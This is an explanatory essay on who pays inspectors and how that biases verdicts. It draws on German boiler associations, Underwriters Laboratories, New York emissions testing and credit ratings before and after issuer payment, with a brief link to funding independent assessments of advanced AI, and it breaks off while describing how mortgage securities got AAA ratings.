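# Who should pay the auditor: private certification and insurance as regulation, and what they imply for advanced AI

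## How private certifiers and insurers can do a regulator's work

In private regulation, private bodies write rules, check whether firms follow them and penalise the firms that don't. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, adds that the rules serve goals people traditionally expect the state to pursue, such as safety. Certifiers, company auditors, credit rating agencies and insurers all do some of this work. But whoever chooses and pays them often has a reason to prefer a favourable verdict to a true one. This problem matters for advanced AI because researchers and legislators now want outside bodies to check the most capable systems. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, modelled their plan on an association that German boiler owners set up in the 1860s.

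### The boiler owners of Mannheim

On 28 January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four other men. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a regional history page, the boiler's hull had a crack, and the boiler burst after the water ran low and the pressure rose. An inspector could have found the crack in time. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but the Grand Duchy of Baden, where Mannheim lay, had no inspections.

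A year later 22 Baden businessmen founded a society to inspect and insure boilers, following what Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* calls the English model. Few owners joined. Membership grew only in 1868, when the Baden trade ministry issued a decree calling on all boiler operators to join, and the society could then afford its first engineer, Carl Isambert. On his first tour he found design faults, wedged safety valves and owners who did not know how to run their equipment safely. His second tour produced far fewer complaints, and a year later he told the general meeting that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. (He was reporting to the people who paid him, so a little caution is in order.)

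Similar associations spread across Germany and eventually became the TÜV organisations. According to the 2022 anniversary history of one of them, TÜV Rheinland, Germany had 18 explosions among 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from three explosions per 10,000 boilers to one. TÜV Rheinland is an interested party, and without a comparison group we can't separate the effect of inspection from that of better boilers. Each inspector decided for himself what counted as sound until engineers agreed common principles for testing materials in 1881 and for calculating boiler bodies in 1884.

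Around 1900 the German states began handing their inspection duties to the associations. This saved the states money, and the firms were glad to keep officials off their premises. The later record has flaws. DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained* notes that a Brazilian dam collapsed, killing hundreds of people, not long after TÜV Süd inspected it.

### Setting a rule, checking it and punishing a breach

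The Mannheim society's articles provided for both inspection and insurance, which put pressure on a firm in different ways. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) defines certification as attesting that a product, service or institution conforms to a specified standard. A certifier punishes a breach by withholding the certificate. An insurer promises to pay for certain losses in return for a premium, so it loses money when it misjudges a risk, and it can punish a careless customer by charging more or refusing cover. Property insurance pays for the owner's own losses. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed, up to a maximum called the policy limit.

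Denying a company certification or insurance is a weak penalty by itself. A manufacturer can sell an uncertified kettle, and a builder can put up an uninsured warehouse, unless a customer, lender or official requires certification or insurance. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing organisation, had the most influence where others required its certification.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where miles of new electrical wiring ran close to cheap jute and plaster. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. *Engineering Progress* (2016), UL's authorised history, recounts that the fair's director strengthened the fire brigade and water supply and adopted stricter inspection, while the insurers brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to examine the wiring and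 exhibits. They insured the fair at least partly because of what he reported. The following year Merrill opened a small laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station.

UL had settled on its procedure by the 1910s. It wrote a standard for each class of product, and manufacturers applied and sent samples. Engineers tested the samples, and a council of outside experts with no commercial interest in the product reviewed the findings. The wait averaged about a month in 1916. About half of the products failed. Those that passed could carry UL's label, and inspectors then visited the factory to check that the goods on the line still matched the sample. Fire insurers, in Lytton's account, made cover conditional on UL-approved building materials, and local governments wrote UL's standards into their building codes, so manufacturers without the label lost customers.

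For a few years in the early 1920s, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) did much of what an aviation authority does now. It issued airworthiness certificates to 35 aeroplanes, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.* (2018), and owners could not get insurance without one. It also registered pilots and wrote rules of the air, one of which required aeroplanes to give way to balloons. The federal government later took over this work.

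Electric irons, by contrast, sold well before UL, the leading certifier, had approved any, even though the early models frequently started fires. They came on the market in 1912, and UL did not list one until 1926.

Insurers supplied most of UL's early money. Wernick names the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association as the first backers, and some electrical manufacturers also helped. The insurers' national association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, later paid for a fireproof headquarters. The insurers' support ended once testing fees from manufacturers covered the costs, in 1916 by Lytton's account and in 1917 by UL's own. Merrill also wanted independence from what some outsiders took to be the insurers' agenda, and an official of the National Board worried that lawsuits over UL's work would involve the Board.

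UL has funded its testing ever since with fees from the firms whose products it tests. To limit the temptation to favour paying clients, UL charged the same fee for a failure as for a pass and forbade its staff to accept gifts from clients. In 2012 it moved testing and certification into for-profit units under a nonprofit parent, and UL Research Institutes' *Our History* now describes three organisations under the UL name.

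### The case for private regulation, and the people it leaves out

Yesim Yilmaz made the general case in *Private Regulation* (1998), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Yilmaz argued that regulation gives customers the information they need to protect themselves from dubious products, and that providing it does not require a government. Yilmaz urged the federal government to consider transferring certification, inspection, monitoring and product testing to independent parties, which might also compete with federal agencies in setting standards. Yilmaz predicted that the system would become more flexible and compliance costs would fall drastically.

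Lytton's case studies support this argument better than the general statement does. Inspections use up an agency's budget but earn a certifier fees, and this seems to make a real difference to how often each inspects. In the late 1930s, sixteen city and state inspectors were responsible for 18,000 kosher food establishments in New York City, more than 1,100 each. In the late 1980s, UL visited factories at least four times a year. Private testers also tend to know the products better, and they revise their standards with experience, while an agency that has struggled to get a rule through its procedures seldom reopens it. Lytton also draws on Ross Cheit's studies of safety standards from the 1970s and 1980s. Cheit judged most private standards reasonable and found that the bad ones were more often too strict than too lax.

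Lytton chose UL and kosher certification because they had worked. He acknowledges that two successes do not justify a general preference for private regulation, and that nobody has an objective benchmark for either one. His evidence shows that private certification can work under favourable conditions, including customers who care about the certificate and certifiers with a reputation to lose, but it does not show how common those conditions are.

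Governments have often required firms to hire a private checker. In *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, McAllister treats this as partly privatising the regulator's job. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) describes several such federal programmes, including those for children's products, medical device facilities and organic food labels. Recent proposals for licensed AI verifiers extend the same idea.

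Insurance premiums can also give owners a reason to invest in safety. Suppose a boiler explosion costs the owner 100,000 marks. At the German rate for 1879, three explosions per 10,000 boilers, the expected loss is 30 marks a year, which is what an insurer would charge before overheads. At the later rate of one per 10,000, it would charge 10. An owner who can get a safer boiler or a better stoker for less than the 20 marks a year he would save will do so without any official telling him to. But insurance can also make owners less careful, because the insurer now bears part of the loss (economists call this moral hazard), so the insurer has a reason to inspect the boiler as well as set the premium.

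Now suppose the explosion also does 300,000 marks of damage to neighbours who cannot recover the money from the owner. The premium stays at 30 marks, and the owner still has no reason to spend more than 20 on safety, although the total saving from the safer boiler is now 80. The main objection to replacing state regulation is that the firm, its customers and its insurer can agree on terms that suit all of them and leave the harm with somebody else. Liability law can make the owner compensate the neighbours, but only as far as they can prove their case and the owner, or his insurer up to the policy limit, can pay.

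Lytton argues that private certifiers are unlikely to write standards that cost industry more than they benefit consumers, because no firm would want to buy them. That seems right, but the same logic implies that firms have little reason to buy standards that benefit only people who are neither their customers nor their insurers.

UL's first official test report, from March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper, which Merrill found to be fireproof but too absorbent to serve as insulation. According to UL's own history, the work of UL and other fire prevention experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos saved many people from fire, but it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it during mining, manufacture or removal. The fire insurers behind the laboratory covered buildings, so a miner's lung disease would not have added to their losses. A government laboratory in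 1894 might well have missed the danger too, but it would have been accountable to the miners.

Critics answered Yilmaz within hours in a press release, preserved in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Think Tank Wins Acclaim for "Sheer Wackiness"*. Michael Lemov, a former general counsel of the National Commission on Product Safety, said that without government oversight the producer with the least interest in safety can keep everyone's standards low. Maura Kealey of the campaign group Public Citizen said that private inspectors would be independent only in the sense that they wouldn't be accountable to the public. These remarks prove nothing by themselves, but Lemov describes a mechanism that researchers can look for in particular markets.

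State regulators are also subject to capture, which happens when a regulator or inspector comes to serve a party with a stake in the verdict instead of the people it is meant to protect. Lytton cites a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air emissions. Regulated firms dominated the agency's contacts before it published its proposals and supplied most of the formal comments afterwards, and the changes to the rules generally favoured them. A fair comparison therefore has to allow that both private bodies and state regulators can go wrong, and much depends on the terms on which each works.

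### Four choices inside the question of who pays

Economists describe the difficulty as a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it, but the agent has its own interests and the principal cannot fully observe what it does. Inspection is more complicated because the people who rely on the inspector's verdict are often not the people who hire the inspector. An inspector here can be any outside body that checks a product or firm and reports a verdict. The question "Who pays?" combines four separate choices.

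A firm that selects its own inspector can threaten to take its business elsewhere, or collect several verdicts and use only the most favourable, a practice known as shopping. It cannot do this if a regulator, a fund or a lottery assigns the inspector. Accreditation, meaning formal approval by a body that can withdraw it, still lets the firm choose, but only among approved inspectors. For instance, the Standards Council of Canada accredited UL in 1993 to certify goods for sale in Canada. A manufacturer could then choose UL for that purpose, but could not choose a certifier that lacked accreditation.

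Whoever funds an audit need not choose the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies contribute to a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. How inspectors are paid also matters. The Orthodox Union, the largest American kosher certifier, collected fees from food companies through its central office and paid its rabbis fixed salaries, so a rabbi lost no income by rejecting a product.

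In its early decades, UL sent favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins, and gave the complete report to the manufacturer. Insurers could look up which products had passed, but a manufacturer whose product had failed could keep the reasons private, make changes and try again. This helps manufacturers improve their products but makes it harder for others to learn how those products failed.

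Last, whom a wrong verdict harms depends on which way it is wrong. A manufacturer whose sound product fails inspection knows at once that it has lost sales, and it complains. A wrong pass hurts people who may not find out for years, if ever, and who have probably never heard of the inspector. Complaints will therefore push an inspector towards leniency, even if nobody offers a bribe, unless someone with money at stake is watching for wrong passes.

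The table shows the usual form of each arrangement. Real schemes mix them.

| Arrangement | Who selects the inspector | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who bears the cost of a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller-paid | The firm under inspection | The same firm | The firm sees everything; others usually see only the pass | Users and bystanders; the inspector risks its reputation and sometimes a lawsuit |
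| Buyer-paid | Those who rely on the verdict | The same people, by fee or subscription | Paying buyers, and anyone they pass it on to | The buyers, and bystanders who bought nothing |
| Pooled | A fund, an association or a regulator | All inspected firms, through a common fund | Whoever the fund's rules name | Users and bystanders; member firms if a scandal damages the whole industry |
| Insurer-led | The insurer | The insurer at first, then the firm through its premium | The insurer, and usually the firm | The insurer up to the policy limit; the firm and its victims beyond it |

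The Mannheim society fits the pooled row fairly well, since the boiler owners jointly supported its engineer. But its first chairman was a manufacturer, and the engineer inspected the members' own boilers. Pooling can therefore leave an inspector dependent on the industry even when it frees the inspector from any one firm.

UL is harder to classify. After insurers stopped funding it, manufacturers' fees put it in the seller-paid row, but insurers still held stock in it, sat on its review councils and decided whose certificates to accept. They also investigated fires for signs that UL had passed something it should have failed. A manufacturer could pay a more lenient laboratory, but an insurer might not have accepted that laboratory's label when deciding whether to cover a building. Many sellers don't have to satisfy anyone who checks which inspector certified them, so they can hire whichever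 one is most likely to pass them.

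## How payment by the seller biases an inspection

Take a laboratory that tests a kettle and finds that it should fail. The manufacturer picked this laboratory from several, pays its fees and will have new kettles to test next year. If the laboratory reports the fault, it may lose the client. If it passes the kettle, it keeps the client but somebody may find out. A laboratory that cared only about money would pass the kettle whenever

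q × V > p × L

Here q is the added chance of losing the client after a fail, and V is the value of that client's future fees. The chance that someone discovers the false pass is p, and L is what the laboratory then loses through fines, lawsuits and departing customers.

If q is 0.6 and V is $500,000, an honest fail costs the laboratory $300,000 on average. With p at 5% and L at $4 million, a false pass costs only $200,000 on average, so the laboratory passes the kettle. If the chance of discovery rises to 10%, a false pass costs $400,000 and the laboratory fails the kettle. The two costs are equal at 7.5%. Real inspectors also have consciences and professional standards, so the condition measures the financial pressure on them but doesn't predict what each one will do.

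Large penalties help less than they seem to, because an inspector can't lose more than it has. If the laboratory is worth $1 million, a $4 million penalty can cost it only $1 million, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 30% for honesty to be more profitable. The chance of discovery is also lower than the chance that the product does harm, because after a fire the laboratory can say that it tested the kettle properly and missed the fault, and often nobody can show otherwise.

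The value of q depends mostly on who selects the inspector. If a regulator assigns the laboratory and the manufacturer can't refuse it, a fail costs the laboratory very little, even though the manufacturer still pays the whole bill. With q at 0.05, the expected loss from an honest fail drops to $25,000, and the original 5% chance of discovery is more than enough. Now let the government refund the manufacturer's inspection fees but leave it free to choose the laboratory. The public is paying, and q is still 0.6. (Assignment won't bring q all the way to zero, since a manufacturer can lobby the regulator for a friendlier laboratory.)

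This also shows the limits of Underwriters Laboratories' rule of charging manufacturers the same fee whether their products passed or failed. The rule protected the fee for the current test, but a manufacturer could still take its business elsewhere the next year.

### Shopping works on honest inspectors too

A seller can get a flattering result even when every inspector reports honestly. Suppose the seller commissions scores from three inspectors who work independently, then publishes only the highest. Each inspector makes random errors that follow a bell curve and are equally likely to raise or lower the score. On average, the published score is about 0.85 standard deviations above the truth, where the standard deviation measures the typical size of an inspector's error. The gap is 0.56 with two inspectors and 1.16 with five.

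Suppose a product deserves 70 points, the pass mark is 75 and inspectors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. One inspector will wrongly pass the product about 31% of the time. The chance that at least one of three will pass it is 67%, and the best of the three scores averages about 78.5. A buyer could allow for this if they knew that the seller had collected three scores, but if they see only a single certificate, they can't tell whether it came from the first inspector or the third.

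The calculation assumes that the inspectors' errors are independent. If inspectors share methods and data, they will also share errors, and the seller will gain less by trying several of them. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors would halve the bias from three scores, to about 0.42 standard deviations. Common standards therefore reduce the bias from shopping, but they don't correct the errors that inspectors share.

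The economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism in 2009 to explain why the incentive to shop for credit ratings apparently had little effect until shortly before the financial crisis, even though bond issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complex, which made them harder to rate accurately. In their model every rating agency gives an unbiased forecast, but issuers gain more from shopping when forecasts are noisier, at the expense of investors who don't allow for it. In the example above, if inspectors' errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three scores overstates the product's quality by 1.7 points on average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it overstates it by 17. Payment by the seller can therefore work tolerably for decades on simple products and then fail on complicated ones, even if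 nobody becomes less honest.

### Why a second inspector can make things worse

Customers usually benefit when firms compete. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010; final version 2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro asked whether this holds for rating agencies when agencies can bias their ratings and issuers can shop for a favorable one.

In their model an investment is good or bad with equal probability. A good one never defaults, and a bad one sometimes does. The agency receives a signal of the investment's quality that is right more often than not. It prepares a report and shows it to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the report published. If an investment with a high rating defaults, the agency's reputation suffers. Some investors, perhaps hedge funds, understand this arrangement and discount the rating accordingly. Others, called trusting investors in the model, take the rating at face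 value. One example is pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out.

Agencies in the model inflate ratings when there are many trusting investors and the expected damage to reputation is small. Both conditions are more likely in a boom. The agencies are also more lenient with large issuers and repeat customers, as one would expect with a larger V. Better methods of assessing risk don't clearly help, because they increase both the agency's gain from inflating a rating and its chance of getting caught.

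In Bolton and colleagues' model, two agencies produce a less efficient market than one over a broad range of assumptions. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating, and the trusting investors see only the ratings the issuer buys. When the researchers extended the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depended on its own conduct, the single agency did better in every case.

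Competition for the seller's business therefore can't be relied on to make verdicts more accurate, and may make them less so. This doesn't justify giving inspectors monopolies, because the model leaves out much of what people dislike about monopolies, such as slow service, and its result depends on there being investors who believe what they read.

One remedy is to make issuers pay before they see the rating. In the model, an agency then gains nothing by inflating it. Issuers could still shop for a favourable rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require every rating an issuer commissions to be published. But an agency that is paid upfront has less reason to invest in accurate work, and somebody may have to oversee its methods.

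Even the first step looks weaker outside the model, because a client who pays in advance this year can still leave next year. Compulsory publication would stop a seller from shopping around and hiding the bad verdicts, but the seller could still guess which inspector will be most lenient and hire only that one. Bolton and colleagues describe related work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, in which a seller may try the strictest certifier first if buyers can't tell that it has tried and failed. Buyers who see a pass from a less strict certifier therefore may not know that a stricter one has already failed the seller.

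### Cars that should have failed

Some of the best evidence from outside finance comes from garages that test cars' exhaust emissions. Federal law requires many American states to run these tests, and most of them license private firms to do it. New York fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages there could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could by passing their cars.

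The test fee was a small part of what a garage stood to lose. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, with gross margins on such repairs typically around 50%. V was therefore perhaps $1,100 for each year that a Jeep owner stayed with the garage. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

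Bennett and colleagues obtained the records of all 28 million computer-based emissions tests that 11,423 stations performed on lighter petrol vehicles in New York State from 2007 to 2010. For each station, they counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood.

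The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect. By the study's rough estimate, at least 39,000 more tests would have failed over the four years if no garage had had a rival so close. Some of these cars would have been heavy polluters, since the worst 1% of cars produce about a fifth of all car emissions.

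A higher pass rate could have innocent causes. The most convincing check for cheating compares cars by how easy they were to cheat on. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks, which finish only after the car has been driven further. The rules allowed two unfinished self-checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on later cars, so cheating was easier on the older cars. Each nearby rival raised the older cars' pass rate by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate.

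Owners of luxury cars were less inclined to switch garages, and competition had no detectable effect on their cars' test results. Garages in their first year of testing, which had few loyal customers and a high risk of closing, responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established garages did.

Another check fits the theory less well. The state had 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, and so had no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues expected nearby garages to make no difference to these stations, and report that they did not become more lenient. But the estimates imply that their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each neighbour, a much larger change than the one at public garages. Fleet stations carried out only about half of one percent of the tests, so this result may not deserve much weight.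 Still, it suggests that crowded places differ from quiet ones in ways that the controls missed. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation, because garages aren't located at random. The contrast between older and newer cars is harder to explain by differences between neighbourhoods, since these would have to affect one group and stop almost exactly where the testing rule changed.

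In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Losing a licence would be a severe loss (L) for a small garage, but the probability of punishment (p) was low. The year's revocations and suspensions equalled about 1.5% of the 11,423 stations in the data, and the chance of punishment for any single false pass must have been far smaller.

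Cheating seems to have been much worse on the older tailpipe tests, which were easier to manipulate. Bennett and colleagues cite separate studies of California, Mexico and New York which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. In a covert programme in Salt Lake City in 2001, nearly 10% of the garages openly tested a different car in place of the customer's.

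The New York drivers both chose the garage and paid it. An extra garage nearby makes it easier for a driver to leave but doesn't change who pays, so the study is better evidence about the effect of letting drivers choose the garage than about the effect of having them pay it. It doesn't show what would have happened if the state had paid the garages and left the drivers free to choose. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is more relevant to such reforms because it changed both how the auditors got their work and how they were paid.

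### Leniency that the inspector doesn't notice

The condition at the start of this section describes an inspector who knows that the product should fail and weighs whether to lie. Clearing a car's fault codes to get it through a test is deliberate. But inspectors often have to make judgements, such as whether a crack is deep enough to matter or whether a manufacturer's explanation for an odd reading is good enough. An inspector who has worked with a client for years, likes the staff and expects to return may give the client the benefit of the doubt each time and sincerely believe every verdict.

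This kind of bias can add up even if no critic could prove any single verdict wrong. If a neutral inspector would fail 100 of 200 borderline products, a slightly indulgent one might fail 80. Twenty more products would then reach the market, and the inspector would have a plausible reason for passing each.

The garage study suggests that leniency can come from a workplace as much as from an individual's greed, although it did not measure unconscious bias. Almost all the testers earned hourly wages, and undercover operations in California had found few bribes to individual inspectors. Bennett and colleagues also cite Pierce and Snyder's earlier finding that testers who moved to a new garage took on its pass rate. A new employee could learn what the garage considers a reasonable pass without ever thinking about the value of future repairs.

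Heavier penalties will reduce this kind of bias less than the arithmetic implies, because a larger L deters people who know they are doing wrong. An inspector who believes the verdict may respond only by keeping better paperwork. Taking away the client's power to dismiss the inspector should reduce both kinds of leniency, because it removes the inspector's reason for wanting to please the client. Back-checks, in which a second inspector independently examines a sample of the same cases, can also reveal a bias across many verdicts that nobody could detect in a single one.

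### How far reputation can be trusted

Inspectors can reply, as rating agencies often have, that their business depends on their reputation and that they would be foolish to risk it for one client. If buyers stop believing a certificate, it no longer helps sellers, who will stop paying for it. An inspector with a valuable reputation therefore has a large L even if no court ever fines it.

For this to work, wrong verdicts have to come to light, and people have to blame them on the inspector rather than on bad luck. Those people must also be able to hurt the inspector by ignoring its certificates. The fire insurers who dealt with Underwriters Laboratories could do so, since they investigated fires and decided whose label to accept. New York's drivers had no reason to avoid a lenient garage. The law required a pass from any licensed garage, so a reputation for leniency would have brought in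 customers. Bolton and colleagues similarly argue that rules forcing fund managers to buy only highly rated investments can give the managers a reason to take ratings at face value. A government that makes a certificate compulsory therefore guarantees the inspectors' income, and may also remove the buyers' main reason to ask whether the certificate is any good.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests the agencies' defence with a formal model of a single agency that earns or loses its reputation over time. According to Bolton and colleagues, the agency in this model can go through cycles in which it rates accurately until investors trust it, then uses up that trust by collecting fees for inflated ratings. Its incentive to tell the truth also weakens as more of its business comes from complex products.

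An extension of the kettle example (not taken from their model) shows why the mix of business matters. The chance of discovery is still 10%, and L is the $4 million that the laboratory earns from its established clients, who would leave after a scandal. Passing one bad product would save the laboratory $300,000 but carry an expected loss of $400,000, so it stays honest. Suppose a new industry then brings ten such clients at once. Passing all ten would save $3 million, but the laboratory can lose its reputation only once, however many bad products it passes. The chance that at least one false pass comes to light is about 65%, so the expected loss is $2.6 million and the laboratory does better by passing them all.

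The example assumes that the new clients would stay after the scandal. If they left too, the laboratory would have more to lose. The model by Mathis and colleagues is also limited, because it contains only one agency, so it can't show the effects of competition, and it treats a complex product simply as one on which the agency's reputation is at stake. Even so, it helps to explain how long-established agencies could give inflated ratings to mortgage securities before 2008. Reputation is a fair safeguard when an inspector has many small clients and the products' faults soon show, but a poor one when a few large clients bring in a new and lucrative kind of work and failures appear late. Mathis and colleagues did not think the agencies' existing business model was good enough, and proposed a new one called "platform-pays".

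## Credit ratings before and after issuers began to pay

Investors paid for bond ratings until about 1970, and the companies and governments that issue bonds have paid for most of them since. Few inspectors have changed who pays them while continuing to inspect the same product. Economists can therefore compare ratings under both arrangements, which they could not do with the records of New York's garages.

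A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can buy and sell. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to miss a payment (default), or of how much the lenders can expect to lose. The grades used by Standard & Poor's (S&P) run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to CCC and lower, with D for a borrower that has defaulted. The NAIC, the association of American state insurance commissioners, points out that a rating covers only this credit risk. The price of an AAA bond can still fall sharply when interest rates rise.

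### Why issuers began to pay

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a book on railway bonds. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) studied this period in *The Value of Ratings* because no regulation yet depended on ratings, so any effect they had on the market must have come from the information in them. For roughly sixty years after 1909, Moody's firm and its competitors earned their money by selling their work to investors.

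Photocopying made it harder for agencies to sell ratings to readers. A subscriber could already tell other investors a rating, which is only a letter or two, and by the 1960s could also copy the analysis on an office photocopier. In the formal model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts 2019), this kind of free riding helps keep investor-paid ratings from dominating the market even though they are more accurate.

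Rating bonds was also becoming more expensive. An agency has to study each new bond and then follow the borrower for years, and companies were issuing more bonds of more kinds. Issuers had a stronger reason to want ratings after the Penn Central railway went bankrupt in 1970 and left short-term debts unpaid, because sound borrowers then needed to reassure nervous lenders. These borrowers could afford to pay far more for a rating than any single subscriber would.

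Regulation gave issuers another reason to pay for ratings. American banking regulators had used ratings since the 1930s to restrict which bonds banks could hold. According to the NAIC, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of nationally recognised rating agencies in the mid-1970s, when it decided to use their ratings to judge how risky securities were. From 1975 the capital that a brokerage firm had to hold depended partly on the ratings of its bonds. An issuer might now pay for a rating that gave investors no new information, because some institutions could not easily buy its bonds without one. The SEC's rule came too late to explain why issuers began to pay, since Moody's started charging them in 1970 and S&P in 1974, but it probably helped to keep the new system in place.

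### The same bonds under two payment systems

For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference to estimate how S&P's switch to charging issuers affected its ratings.

Jiang and colleagues took corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's, to see whether S&P's ratings changed after it began charging issuers in July 1974. Comparing only S&P's ratings before and after the switch would not have isolated the effect of the fees, because the United States went through a recession at about that time, and the companies that issued bonds in 1977 may have been more or less creditworthy than those of 1972. A change in the economy, or in the kind of company that was borrowing, should affect both agencies' ratings of the same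 bond. If S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's just when S&P changed its fees, the economy is an unlikely cause.

Before S&P began charging issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a whole category and leaving the rest unchanged. The researchers estimate that this lowered the interest rate on the average bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

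S&P raised its ratings only on bonds likely to bring in higher fees and on bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. In both cases its conflict of interest was greater. If S&P had simply decided in 1974 that its standards were too strict, its ratings would probably have risen on the other bonds as well.

The comparison shows that S&P's ratings rose to Moody's level, but not which level was right. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) makes this argument with data on defaults. It reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted default more accurately and promptly relative to those of investor-paid agencies. On this reading, the higher ratings were better informed, which is plausible because an issuer that pays for a rating may be more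 willing to open its books, and the fees can pay for more analysts.

The pattern in the fees fits a conflict of interest better, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that S&P was learning more about its clients. Larger fees probably came from larger bond issues, which S&P may have studied more carefully. S&P could also have both learned more about its clients and become more willing to give them the benefit of the doubt. Either way, the shift was modest, and an investor who knew about it could have allowed for it by treating some S&P ratings as slightly generous.

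### Comparisons with agencies that investors pay

A few agencies still charge investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared the ratings of one of them, Rapid Ratings, with those of Moody's, which is paid by issuers. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to identify companies in danger of default. Moody's tries to avoid changing a rating only to reverse it soon afterwards, so some of the delay could have been deliberate. Its ratings still lagged after the researchers allowed for this.

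Rapid Ratings also ranked companies' risk more accurately, as measured by accuracy ratios. If each company that later defaulted is paired with each company that didn't, the accuracy ratio equals the share of pairs in which the agency gave the defaulter the worse rating, minus the share in which it gave the defaulter the better one. An agency that gets 14 of 16 pairs right and 2 wrong scores 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.

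The measure depends only on the order in which an agency ranks companies, so an agency could raise every rating by a full grade and keep the same score. Moody's lower score therefore means that it put some companies in the wrong order, but it doesn't show whether Moody's ratings as a whole were too high.

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared the quality of S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to cover them. Egan-Jones started covering different companies at different times. Once investors could compare its ratings with those of S&P, which issuers pay, S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes contained more information.

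A likely reason is that a second rating makes it easier to catch a mistake. In the kettle example, it raises p, the chance that somebody discovers a false pass. Egan-Jones could apparently have this effect despite being far smaller than S&P. In the annual filings for 2023, well after Xia's study, Egan-Jones reported 20 credit analysts and S&P reported 1,636. This is encouraging for back-checks because it suggests that a small independent checker can improve a much larger inspector's work.

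Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, which could explain some of these results. It presumably covered the companies its subscribers asked about, and investors tend to ask about companies that are in the news or in trouble. S&P would probably have watched those companies more closely even if Egan-Jones had not covered them. Comparing them with similar companies that Egan-Jones did not cover helps only as far as researchers can measure what makes them similar.

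The comparison between Moody's and Rapid Ratings has a different weakness because the agencies use different methods. Rapid Ratings applies statistical models to companies' accounts, while Moody's relies much more on analysts' judgement, so Rapid Ratings' better ranking could come mostly from its method rather than from who pays it. Both studies also depend on companies that an investor-paid agency considered worth covering, so they provide little evidence about obscure borrowers whose bonds no one else wanted rated.

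More recent evidence suggests a smaller advantage for investor payment. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with each of three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment system produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so the payment system cannot explain the difference between them. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several steps at once. There is therefore stronger evidence that investor-paid agencies react sooner than that they judge credit risk better.

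### How mortgage securities got their AAA ratings

What happened to mortgage ratings in the financial crisis of 2008 had no parallel in the corporate bond market. To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the payments in layers, or tranches. If borrowers default, the bottom tranche loses money first, and the top one loses money only after the losses have used up every tranche beneath it. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does the same with a pool of other debts, which at the time were often tranches of mortgage securities. The rating agency had to decide how much of the pool deserved an AAA rating. The larger that share, the more the bank earned, because AAA securities sold for the highest price.

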